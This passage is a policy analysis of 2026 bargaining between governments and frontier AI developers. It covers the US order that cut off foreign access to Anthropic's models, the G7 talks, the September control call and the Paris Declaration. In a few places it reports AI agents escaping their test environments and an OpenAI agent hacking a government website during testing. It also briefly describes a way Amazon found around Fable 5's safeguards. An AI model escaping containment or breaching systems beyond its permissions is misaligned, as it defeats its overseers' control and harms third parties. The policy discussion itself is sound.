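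The Commission's new legal powers may also have helped. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had said that once the powers took effect in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the powers took effect. But Anthropic had agreed in principle by June, and the Commission has not said whether its powers made the difference. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) complained that the EU had spent weeks petitioning a private American company, and argued that the AI Office needed to be able to evaluate models' hacking abilities itself.

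### The network of institutes

Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The new name fits the work better, since the members compare testing methods and do not set safety rules.

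Their joint tests have been modest. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see why their results differed. The second, led by Singapore and Japan, covered a Mistral AI model and a Google model in ten languages. A third, in 2025, examined AI agents, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. This work matters because small choices, such as how many attempts a model gets, can change a score considerably. Governments can't rely on one another's results until they know how their methods differ.

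The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, so no developer had to give permission. The network has no power to demand access to models whose weights are private, and no agreed response if a company refuses a member access. Because the United States is a member, the network could not easily act as a buyers' coalition against American developers. It also did not stop the US government from putting itself ahead of AISI in September.

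### A side deal or a shared evaluator

Britain's access could weaken any coalition of middle powers. A government that already sees unreleased models has less to gain from a joint demand and more to lose if the demand annoys Anthropic or the White House. This holds even if nobody meant the access as a bribe. AISI got it before anyone was seriously proposing a coalition, but developers can still withdraw it. As with the side deal in the four-state example, even a small privilege could keep a state out.

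Evaluation access does not seem to have stopped British ministers from calling for oversight of AI developers. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to pursue common safety standards. Narayan prepared a speech saying that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves in the same week that Washington restored AISI's access. But neither man threatened the companies, and supporting common standards is much easier than closing a market.

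The more hopeful possibility is that other countries use AISI as a shared evaluator, which to some extent they already do. Anyone can read its results for Mythos, and organisations abroad use its testing software. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* brings together two years of tests. Sharing results would also partly answer Clegg's objection.

But AISI publishes only a summary. It can't publish the details of a working attack, and other governments can't choose what it tests. Japan, for example, might want tests in Japanese or on the software its railways use. The arrangement also has a single point of failure, since any country that relied on AISI for early warnings would have lost them when Britain did in September.

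In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, proposed that Britain work with France, Germany and Canada on AI. Britain and Germany have also issued a joint statement on understanding and managing the risks of advanced AI. The three countries are natural partners for a shared evaluator, since Canada and France belong to the network of institutes and Germany's BSI knows a great deal about cybersecurity. The EU's AI Act limits the terms that France and Germany could offer developers, but they could still contribute staff, money and test questions.

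Such a group would need developers to agree that access belongs to all four countries and that each receives the detailed findings. Otherwise, it would just be a British institute with foreign visitors. Under such an agreement, a company could not shut out Germany while keeping Britain content, and a request from Washington to exclude one partner would affect a treaty ally's work as well as Britain's. Britain would give up some of its privilege in return for protection. The United States might resist because more people would see the most sensitive models.

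The four countries could still study some risks without early access to closed frontier models, by testing comparable models with downloadable weights a few months later. The AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese models of this kind, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. But the governments would miss the chance to prepare before attackers had similar abilities, and they would learn nothing about the faults of a particular closed model.

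## June 2026: the United States cuts off foreign access to Anthropic's models

In June 2026, the White House issued an order that barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. The order was unrelated to any foreign safety rule, but it affects what such rules can achieve, because a government that threatens to close its market now has to consider that the United States could withdraw the product first.

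### From wider access to none in ten days

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about 150 organisations to the project on 2 June. Most provided critical infrastructure, and all had to meet security requirements before they could use Mythos Preview. A Financial Times list, quoted in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, included organisations in Australia, Canada, India, Japan, South Korea and eight European countries.

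A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public, and its filters passed requests about hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners. The US government and AISI had tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

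Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found a narrower way around the safeguards. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it on 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign staff.

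Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed online. The letter named only the two new models, so the organisations that had just gained access to Mythos Preview should have been able to keep it.

### A disputed reason

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Semafor reported that officials also suspected that a group linked to China had used the same technique, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with it.

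Anthropic said that Amazon's researchers had asked Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws, and that the model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and China's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it also reported that the Commerce Department's own AI testers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

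Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that this dispute had any connection with the June order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, publicly celebrated the order. The published evidence makes a worldwide shutdown look excessive, though officials may have known things they did not publish.

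### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. It used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The government had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

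Commerce relied on two provisions, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. One covers military intelligence work by a short list of countries, including China and Russia, yet the order applied to citizens of every foreign country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Both provisions cover exports, and answering a question over the internet is probably not an export. A customer in Paris sends a prompt and gets a reply, while the model's weights stay on a server. Regulators have treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests many members thought existing law did not cover it.

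Commerce could reply that foreign companies copy American models by training their own on those models' answers, a practice called distillation. It could also argue that some answers, such as working attack code, are themselves controlled technology. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond the law. Commerce withdrew the order a week later.

These doubts give foreign buyers little protection. Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied within hours, because breaking it could have brought criminal penalties. A court case would probably have taken months.

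### How the restrictions ended

The United States first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Those partners were all American organisations.

On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, to only a small group of customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the US government requested this, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved the customers one by one. The government later dropped this restriction too.

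The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. It had a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic was still talking to the government about when its foreign partners could have access to Mythos 5.

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick listed Anthropic's commitments and warned that Commerce could reimpose the controls if the company did not meet them (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The letter and Anthropic's announcement show that Washington obtained much of what middle powers have been asking for.

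| Demand | What Anthropic promised the US government |
|---|---|
| Evaluation access | early access to major new models and their safeguards, with staff and computing power to support the testing |
| Incident reporting | prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and of malicious activity |
| Safety conditions | detecting and fixing security risks, with the controls as a possible penalty |

Some of these commitments only extended work Anthropic already did with the government, but one state obtained them in 18 days by carrying out a threat that took the company's newest products off every market at once. This is good evidence that a developer will make safety commitments quickly when refusing is expensive. No coalition of middle powers could impose a comparable loss, because Anthropic would still have its American customers.

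### What the allies asked for at Evian

Foreign politicians at first responded separately. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not "build out and diversify" (Fortune, 2026). In Britain, the Labour MP Al Carns complained that hospitals and companies had lost a model they were trying out. The European Commission accepted that a dangerous model might need restrictions but objected to applying them to trusted partners. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, *AI takes centre stage at G7*, 2026).

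The G7 summit in Evian, France, began three days after the order. At the opening dinner, several delegations asked Lutnick about exempting "trusted partners" from the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that these partners could be countries or companies. French President Macron discussed options directly with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026).

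On 17 June the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of the main AI companies. Macron said afterwards that he had pleaded forcefully for access, and called the American order "strictly nationalist" (Newsday, 2026). He argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). Amodei proposed a coalition of countries with structured access to frontier models, and Carney agreed that the United States could lead it (ICT Business, *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*).

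The summit produced nine joint statements, none of them about access to models. In the statement on economic growth, the G7 (2026) leaders asked finance ministers to discuss the risks of AI and asked cybersecurity experts to share more information. Bitter (2026) points out in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the leaders also agreed to work towards impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Macron (2026) announced in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron* that democracies would build a platform for cooperation on frontier models, and that ministers would meet in September to finish the work.

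The allies made similar private requests but no joint public demand, and they did not say what they would do if Washington refused. They asked for access to models, not for safety commitments, and a government that has just made such a request will find it hard to threaten to ban the same model a few months later.

The requests show little sign of having changed the outcome. The first exemption, nine days after the summit, went only to Americans, and Lutnick tied the final lifting of the order to Anthropic's security work. He had heard the allies' complaints in person and may have taken them into account, but he was also hearing from American business. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that over 80 cybersecurity specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, called for an end to the order in an open letter. Washington also had a reason to settle even without foreign pressure, because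 a long ban could have damaged confidence in the whole American AI industry.

### When the home state can withdraw the product

In the four-state example, a fine meant that governments didn't have to ban the product themselves. But a fine doesn't stop the home state from cutting off the country that imposed it.

Suppose that a cut-off would also prevent the test. If a state sees a one-in-six chance of a cut-off, it has a five-in-six chance of getting the test, a gain of 10, and a one-in-six chance of losing the product, a loss of 50. The expected gain and loss are then equal. If the risk is any higher, the state does better to keep quiet.

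The June order does not prove that Washington would retaliate in this way. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was probably about security and should not be read as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. Americans lost access too, which supports this reading. But a foreign minister considering a safety rule has reason to worry whatever the motive was, because the United States can cut off access in an afternoon and the company will obey.

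Carrying out the threat would also hurt the United States, because American developers lose sales in each country it cuts off and customers elsewhere may start looking for other suppliers. Threatening to suspend access for a few weeks is therefore more credible than threatening a permanent ban.

A second problem is that a developer may be unable to keep its promises. Suppose Anthropic had agreed to give Japanese evaluators a version of every new model without safeguards four weeks before release. It would have needed an American licence to do so under an order like the one in June. If it didn't get the licence and Japan fined it for breaking the agreement, the company would be punished for obeying its own government.

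This conflict could be more severe for the EU, since the Commission can legally demand a model's weights. If the US government forbade their transfer, the developer would risk either a European fine or criminal penalties at home, and would probably accept the fine.

Contracts could deal with part of this problem by barring a developer from selling a model in the coalition's countries unless it had handed the model over for testing, even if its home state had forbidden the handover. This would protect those countries from using an untested model and give the company a reason to lobby Washington for a licence. Meanwhile, the coalition's own businesses would have to do without the model.

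Passing a test also gives a developer less security than it might have hoped. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that the American and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but the model was offline three days after launch.

### The frontier premium

How much a cut-off hurts depends on the gap between the best systems and open-source or other cheap alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a 2026 paper by Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this gap the "frontier premium".

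The loss of 50 in the example applies when nothing can replace the product. If a free model could do most of the same work, a state might lose only 8 by being cut off. It could then risk making its demand even if it saw a 55% chance of that happening. Its threat to ban the product would also become believable, because it would lose less from the ban than it would gain from the test.

The Carnegie analysis combines the premium with the speed of progress to produce four scenarios. The last column of this table, which is not part of that analysis, applies the four-state example to each scenario.

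| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Buyers' leverage over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | fast | large | very little, unless they control something the United States needs |
| Tiered Access | slow | large | little, because they compete with one another for better access |
| Transform or Die | fast | small | some, because they can change supplier, but delays are costly |
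| Adopt for Advantage | slow | small | the most, because they can change supplier and can afford to wait |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds systems that rivals cannot easily copy. Developers learn to prevent distillation, the United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese models grows. The US government then has the means and a motive to restrict the best models. Winter-Levy and coauthors see the beginnings of this in the June restrictions. They advise some middle powers to hold a place in the supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off.

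Tiered Access would leave buyers almost as dependent but give them more time to negotiate. That time would not necessarily help a coalition, because if Canada had better access than Spain, Canada would have a privilege to protect and Spain would have a reason to seek its own arrangement.

Even when the premium is small and buyers can turn to another supplier, the speed of progress matters. In Transform or Die, a three-month test might end just as the next model appears, and companies would complain about every week of delay. In Adopt for Advantage, a country could use last year's model during the test and lose very little.

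Buyers have the most leverage when a promise from an American developer would protect them least. When the premium is small, anyone can download a model nearly as dangerous as the best ones and remove its safeguards. A coalition might then persuade Anthropic to accept all of the coalition's tests and still face attacks from people using another model. In Chokepoint World, a promise from one or two companies would cover most of the danger, but buyers would have little means of getting it.

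The evidence from 2026 suggests that the premium is somewhere in the middle and shrinking. AISI estimated that the lag of leading Chinese open-weight models at hacking had fallen to between four and seven months. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Kimi K2.7 also matched Fable 5 on the one attack in Amazon's report, though that attack was simple enough for much weaker models too.

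How much a gap of several months matters depends on what the model is used for. When progress is fast, a bank could be in serious trouble if its attackers have a model six months ahead of its own, while someone who uses AI to summarise documents may not notice the difference. Estimates of how far open models lag in hacking also do not measure their lag in other work, such as biology.

Unlike an American service, an open-weight model cannot be switched off once a country has a copy. During the June ban, companies rushed to arrange backup contracts with non-American suppliers of such models, according to the security executive Alex Stamos, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. But a country still needs the computing power to run the model, and it may not want a Chinese model in its ministries or power stations.

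The ban was a mild test of losing access to frontier models, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and its users could go back to Opus 4.8 or OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Losing access to every new American model for a year would be much worse.

### Whether shared exposure helps a coalition

The order may also have made a coalition easier to form. In the dispute over digital taxes, Canada faced American pressure alone. In June, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU all lost access to the same models on the same evening, and none had an exemption to protect. Andrea Renda, research director at the think tank CEPS, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

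This could change the outcome of the four-state example. No state joined because each member would have lost 15 to retaliation and gained only 10 from the test. This result depended on a state being safe if it stayed out. If a state instead expects to lose 6 from sudden American restrictions whatever it does, and 15 in total if it joins, then joining adds a loss of only 9. That is less than the gain of 10, so a state whose membership would secure the test has a reason to join.

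Later events partly fit this argument. Macron's plan for a September meeting came directly out of the Evian discussions, and the allies' joint statements that autumn went further than anything they had said together in June. But the June order was only one possible cause, because several AI systems had escaped from their test environments in the meantime, which gave governments another reason to act.

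The proposed exemption for trusted partners, however, would encourage governments to compete with each other instead of bargaining together. Each would have to persuade Washington that it deserved trust, and Regnier's remark about Europe was already an attempt to do so. Carney had warned at Davos about this kind of competition. The usual ways of reducing dependence do not require a coalition either. France promised more money for its own AI industry, and Forethought, a research group, suggests that countries host data centres in return for guaranteed access.

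Fear of another cut-off may therefore unite the allies around seeking reliable access first, ahead of safety commitments. The United States could promise them reliable access without conceding anything on safety. A government with that promise would then have more to lose by supporting a safety demand that the United States opposed.

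## The joint call of September 2026 and the Paris Declaration of November

At Evian, the allies asked Washington for access to American models. In the autumn they asked the developers for safety commitments, first in a call that only governments signed and then in a declaration that OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. These two documents are the closest middle powers have come to bargaining collectively with frontier developers.

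### Norway and Finland launch a call

In mid-September Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, began contacting other leaders about AI. The week before, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had publicly warned about the speed of AI development. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), Støre argued that if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, governments would have stepped in.

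Støre and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) gives its aim as keeping the most advanced models under human control. The call addresses each of its three demands to a different group:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
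- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross agreed levels of capability.

"Mandatory" is weaker than it looks, because the leaders asked companies to put the tests in their own protocols, and a company can remove a test from a protocol it wrote. No government promised in the call to require testing by law, although the EU already had such a law.

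The second demand helps explain why Kenya, Kazakhstan and Moldova signed. Few countries could test a frontier model themselves, so a coalition that shared its evaluators' work with poorer members would give them something they could not easily get alone. The leaders also promised not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

The launch list had 22 names, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. A version the Dutch government released the next day had 21 countries, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing.

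### The companies' accord at the White House

About a week later, AI and technology executives signed their own accord after a White House meeting. Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) describes strong pressure for regulation as reports of AI systems escaping their limits accumulated. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had hacked into an Australian government website during testing.

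American developers would rather make promises in Washington than at a meeting of foreign governments. In Washington they can deal with the government that can restrict their exports, as it did in June, without having to satisfy twenty others. An accord under which companies police themselves also lets them judge whether they have kept it.

Australia shows what this means for a middle power. OpenAI's agent broke into its government's website, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had signed the September call. But a self-policing accord made in Washington gives Australia no way to check whether OpenAI has improved its testing, and no remedy if it has not.

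### Macron brings governments and companies together

On 9 November President Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. The participants included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Microsoft president Brad Smith and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the resulting declaration.

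The signatories said they were building on efforts that included the September call and the G7's June meeting on AI. WGAU's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that Altman had already asked for an "international forum" at the June meeting.

The list changed quickly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation. The Dutch government's list of 10 November, the latest official one, names nine governments and nine companies. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined, but the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

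The official copies differ on verification. The Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) list it among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy leaves it out. The difference has little practical effect, since no later clause sets up a way to verify anything.

### What happened to the three demands

| Subject | September call | Paris Declaration |
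|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "mandatory", within companies' own protocols | no promise about timing |
| Access for outside evaluators | "sufficient access to assess risks" | developers support evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Publishing results | companies' safety protocols should be transparent | signatories publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format |
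| Incident reporting | governments should share reports of serious incidents | signatories "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of exploring a joint mechanism |
| Shutdown | not mentioned | developers put shutdown mechanisms in place |
| Safety standards | governments should coordinate common standards | strict compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise |
| International institution | UN members should explore one | not mentioned |
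| Whistleblowers | not mentioned | governments offer confidential channels |

The provisions on evaluation access were weakened the most. The developers did not promise to let anyone test a model before release, or to provide any particular level of access. They qualified even their general support for evaluation with "where appropriate" and by tying it to existing practices and arrangements.

The second qualification could matter a great deal. If the White House again asked developers to keep new models from Britain's AI Security Institute, as it did in September, a developer could comply and plausibly say it was following an existing arrangement. The White House accord might also count as such an arrangement.

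The companies' presence probably softened the Paris text, since they had to sign it. But France, Britain and Japan had not signed the September call, so they may also have wanted weaker wording. The drafts are not public, and the Paris text was not simply an edited version of the September call.

The Paris text is more detailed on incident reporting but no firmer. It covers AI control incidents, in which a system acts outside its developer's control, as well as serious cyber incidents. The signatories also envisage companies warning one another directly, which could be faster than going through a ministry. But they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help", so there may be no joint system at all.

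The developers' most definite promise was to put shutdown mechanisms in place for models within their control, including during training and internal use. They did not add "where appropriate" to this promise. It probably requires little new work for models on sale, because Anthropic showed in June that it could switch off two models within hours. Covering training and internal use goes further. But the text does not specify who may order a shutdown or what should trigger one, and it lists restrictions and pauses as acceptable examples of shutdown mechanisms.

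Another clause could be more useful to middle powers. The signatories committed to ensuring "strict compliance" with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. If Canada set a standard for testing before release, it could remind OpenAI of that commitment. OpenAI might answer that the competent authority is the American one. The text does not settle which country's authority is competent, so Canada's position would be stronger if its standard were also law.

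The signatories agreed to create a shared public repository, which could hold testing methods, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. This is the easiest promise to check, because anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists and which companies have contributed. However, the developers can still decide that an awkward result is too sensitive to publish.

### Who signed each text

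| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both texts | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway |
| September call only (launch list, 21 September) | Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, and the European Commission |
| Paris Declaration only (list of 10 November) | France, Japan, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |

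Only five of the 20 countries on the September launch list also signed in Paris. The 24 countries that signed at least one of the texts have roughly 750 million people, about twice as many as the United States and more than twice the 340 million or so in the nine countries that signed in Paris. These figures overstate the coalition's buying power, since people in Kenya and Sierra Leone spend far less on AI than Americans do.

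The European Commission's absence matters most, because the Commission already enforces binding safety rules on frontier developers and can fine those that break them. Neither it nor Germany appears to have given a public reason for not signing. The Commission may have had no need for promises weaker than EU law, though it already had its enforcement powers when its president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the September call.

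A better guess may be that the Commission did not want to sign a safety declaration alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which by November it was formally questioning about agents that had escaped from test environments. This would not explain Germany's absence, and three EU members (Finland, France and the Netherlands) did sign. Some governments may not have had time to approve the text, which remained open for others to join.

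The promises about shutdown and evaluation apply to "developers of frontier models", so they may require little from three of the companies on the list. Synthesia makes video avatars, Black Forest Labs makes image generators, and Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models. Of the others, OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier models by any definition, and Microsoft, Mistral AI and Cohere build large models of their own.

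Google's absence leaves a bigger gap. Unlike Meta, which had also refused the EU's Code of Practice, Google had already signed it. The Code contains more detailed promises about outside testing than the Paris text, so it seems unlikely that Google objected to the text because it was too strict. Without Google, the declaration gives OpenAI and Anthropic no assurance that their closest rival will accept the same delays and costs.

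Companies sometimes signed without their home governments. Black Forest Labs is German and Domyn is Italian, but Germany did not sign in Paris and Italy was on neither list. A company can therefore support a safety text without its government, at least when the text requires little of it.

### What governments threatened and offered

The governments did not threaten the developers in either text. They did not make market access, public contracts or data-centre permits depend on compliance, and they set no deadline after which they would legislate.

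The signatories did offer some things in Paris. They agreed on the need for a predictable regulatory framework and noted that governments could use "clear incentives" to encourage safety. Governments also recognised that the law should be clear about who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders. The declaration presents this partly as legal certainty for companies, but it could equally lead to stricter liability, though no government committed to a rule.

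The companies also gained some public credit. An executive who signs a safety declaration beside Macron and Carney can point to it when a legislator proposes something stricter. In the four-state example, a full test cost the developer 30. Suppose supporting evaluation on existing terms costs it 1 and the goodwill from signing is worth 3. The developer would sign the weaker promise, but it would refuse the full test because the governments have attached no penalty to refusing.

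This is roughly what happened, though the example cannot prove why. The developers made their firmest promises about matters they controlled themselves, and qualified the promise that would have let outsiders delay a product. In June, by contrast, the United States had obtained early access to Anthropic's major new models by cutting off foreign users and keeping the power to do so again.

### CeSIA's criticism and the case for a first step

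The day after the meeting, Stanciuc reported that CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, had said the Paris Declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc also noted that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. CeSIA had reason to be disappointed by this, because it had helped to organise a 2025 appeal for international "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that governments would ban outright.

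The criticism is fair. If a developer released a model without letting any outsider test it, a government accusing it of breaking the declaration would have to show that testing was appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing arrangements. Even if the government succeeded, the developer would face no penalty under the declaration. A shared limit, such as a level of hacking ability that requires a pause, would have made a breach much easier to recognise.

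Macron was more positive. He wrote on X that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: independent and public evaluation of risks, better sharing of alerts, and more responsibility for developers. This overstated the agreement, since Bessent took part but his government did not sign.

The strongest argument for the declaration is that voluntary promises can prepare the way for law. The promises companies made in Seoul in 2024 led several of them to publish risk frameworks, and European and Californian rules later required such frameworks. A shared repository and common incident categories could help future regulators in the same way.

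The Seoul promises had a deadline, so METR could count the companies that had published a framework on time. The Paris signatories set no date for the repository, the shutdown mechanisms or their next meeting. Without dates, it is hard to tell a delay from a broken promise. Governments could partly correct this by publishing a timetable now, without the companies' permission.

Norway has started on some of the follow-up. It will make frontier AI safety its main focus when it chairs digital cooperation among the eight Nordic and Baltic countries in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). Six of the eight were on the September launch list. Three days after the Paris meeting, Norway and Britain agreed to explore sharing good practice in testing AI and to look for ways their international initiatives could support each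 other. The agreement, set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain has the most ambitious plan for a further agreement. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for a global deal (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). Britain will hold the 2027 presidency of the G20, which consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he wanted common principles and standards that would provide transparency and access (B.T., *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder*, 2026). He also argued that governments, not technology companies, should make the biggest decisions about AI (Koopman, *UK to champion global AI rulebook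 during G20 presidency*, 2026).

On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists four guardrails: people must be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, developers must disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts must check safety, and there must be safeguards against misuse. These overlap heavily with the declaration the companies signed in Paris. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards before the G20 meets in Miami, which could add the deadlines and levels of access that the declaration lacks.

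Burnham hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), though he told a parliamentary committee that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. If Anthropic's June forecast is right, many other companies will have models as capable as Mythos well before the summit.

Burnham has proposed sharing the institute's expertise with other countries and helping developers with independent evaluations. Britain's latest budget set aside £500 million for cyber defences, frontier AI testing, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. Burnham has discussed the plan with Amodei and with Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, and intends to speak to Altman. If those talks brought Google into the compact, that alone would improve on the Paris list.

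Burnham is not making much of a threat, however. Asked about a British AI law, he said common international principles should come first, and his government has no timetable for a bill. In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive legislation, but the government's response in November stressed the role of existing regulators.

That order weakens his bargaining position. In the tax talks, European countries passed their own digital taxes first, which gave the United States a reason to negotiate. If developers know that Britain will wait for the G20, they can delay British legislation by letting the G20 talks drag on. Burnham could reduce this risk by preparing a bill now and promising to introduce it if there is no agreement by a fixed date.

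At least eight of the 19 countries in the G20 have signed the September call or the Paris Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Kingdom. The United States and China have signed neither. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both countries to secure global guardrails.

That is true of rules about what developers do in their own laboratories, since only the developers' home states can easily inspect those laboratories. It is less clearly true of conditions on selling a model in Britain or Japan, which each country can set under its own law. Including the two home states would therefore give an agreement more reach, but the G20 works by consensus, so either of them could block it or insist on weaker terms. The OECD's plan to share out taxing rights stalled similarly because the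 United States did not ratify it.

On 4 December, Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026) summarised a Politico report on Burnham's attempt to build what it called a coalition of the willing. The obstacles included American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable. Such a coalition could go ahead without the United States or China, but Burnham would then have to decide what its members would do about a developer that refused to take part.

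## Proposals to add leverage: chips, data centres and a shared developer

If a developer refused the terms of a British-led coalition, the members could ban its product, which would hurt their own economies, or impose fines, which might bring American retaliation. Researchers and campaigners have suggested ways to give the coalition more leverage. Some middle powers make parts of the chips that every frontier developer needs, and others have land and electricity for data centres. A group of countries could also build a frontier model of its own. The most drastic idea is a treaty whose members would put pressure on anyone trying to build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly everything.

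### Who controls the chip supply chain

American companies such as Nvidia design most of the chips that train and run frontier models but rely on foreign suppliers to make them. Several of those suppliers control a chokepoint, a production step that few companies can perform and others cannot quickly replicate.

| Place | Chokepoint | Share of world supply | Speed of a restriction's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
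| Netherlands | ASML's machines for printing the most advanced chips | 100% | slow, since chipmakers keep the machines they have |
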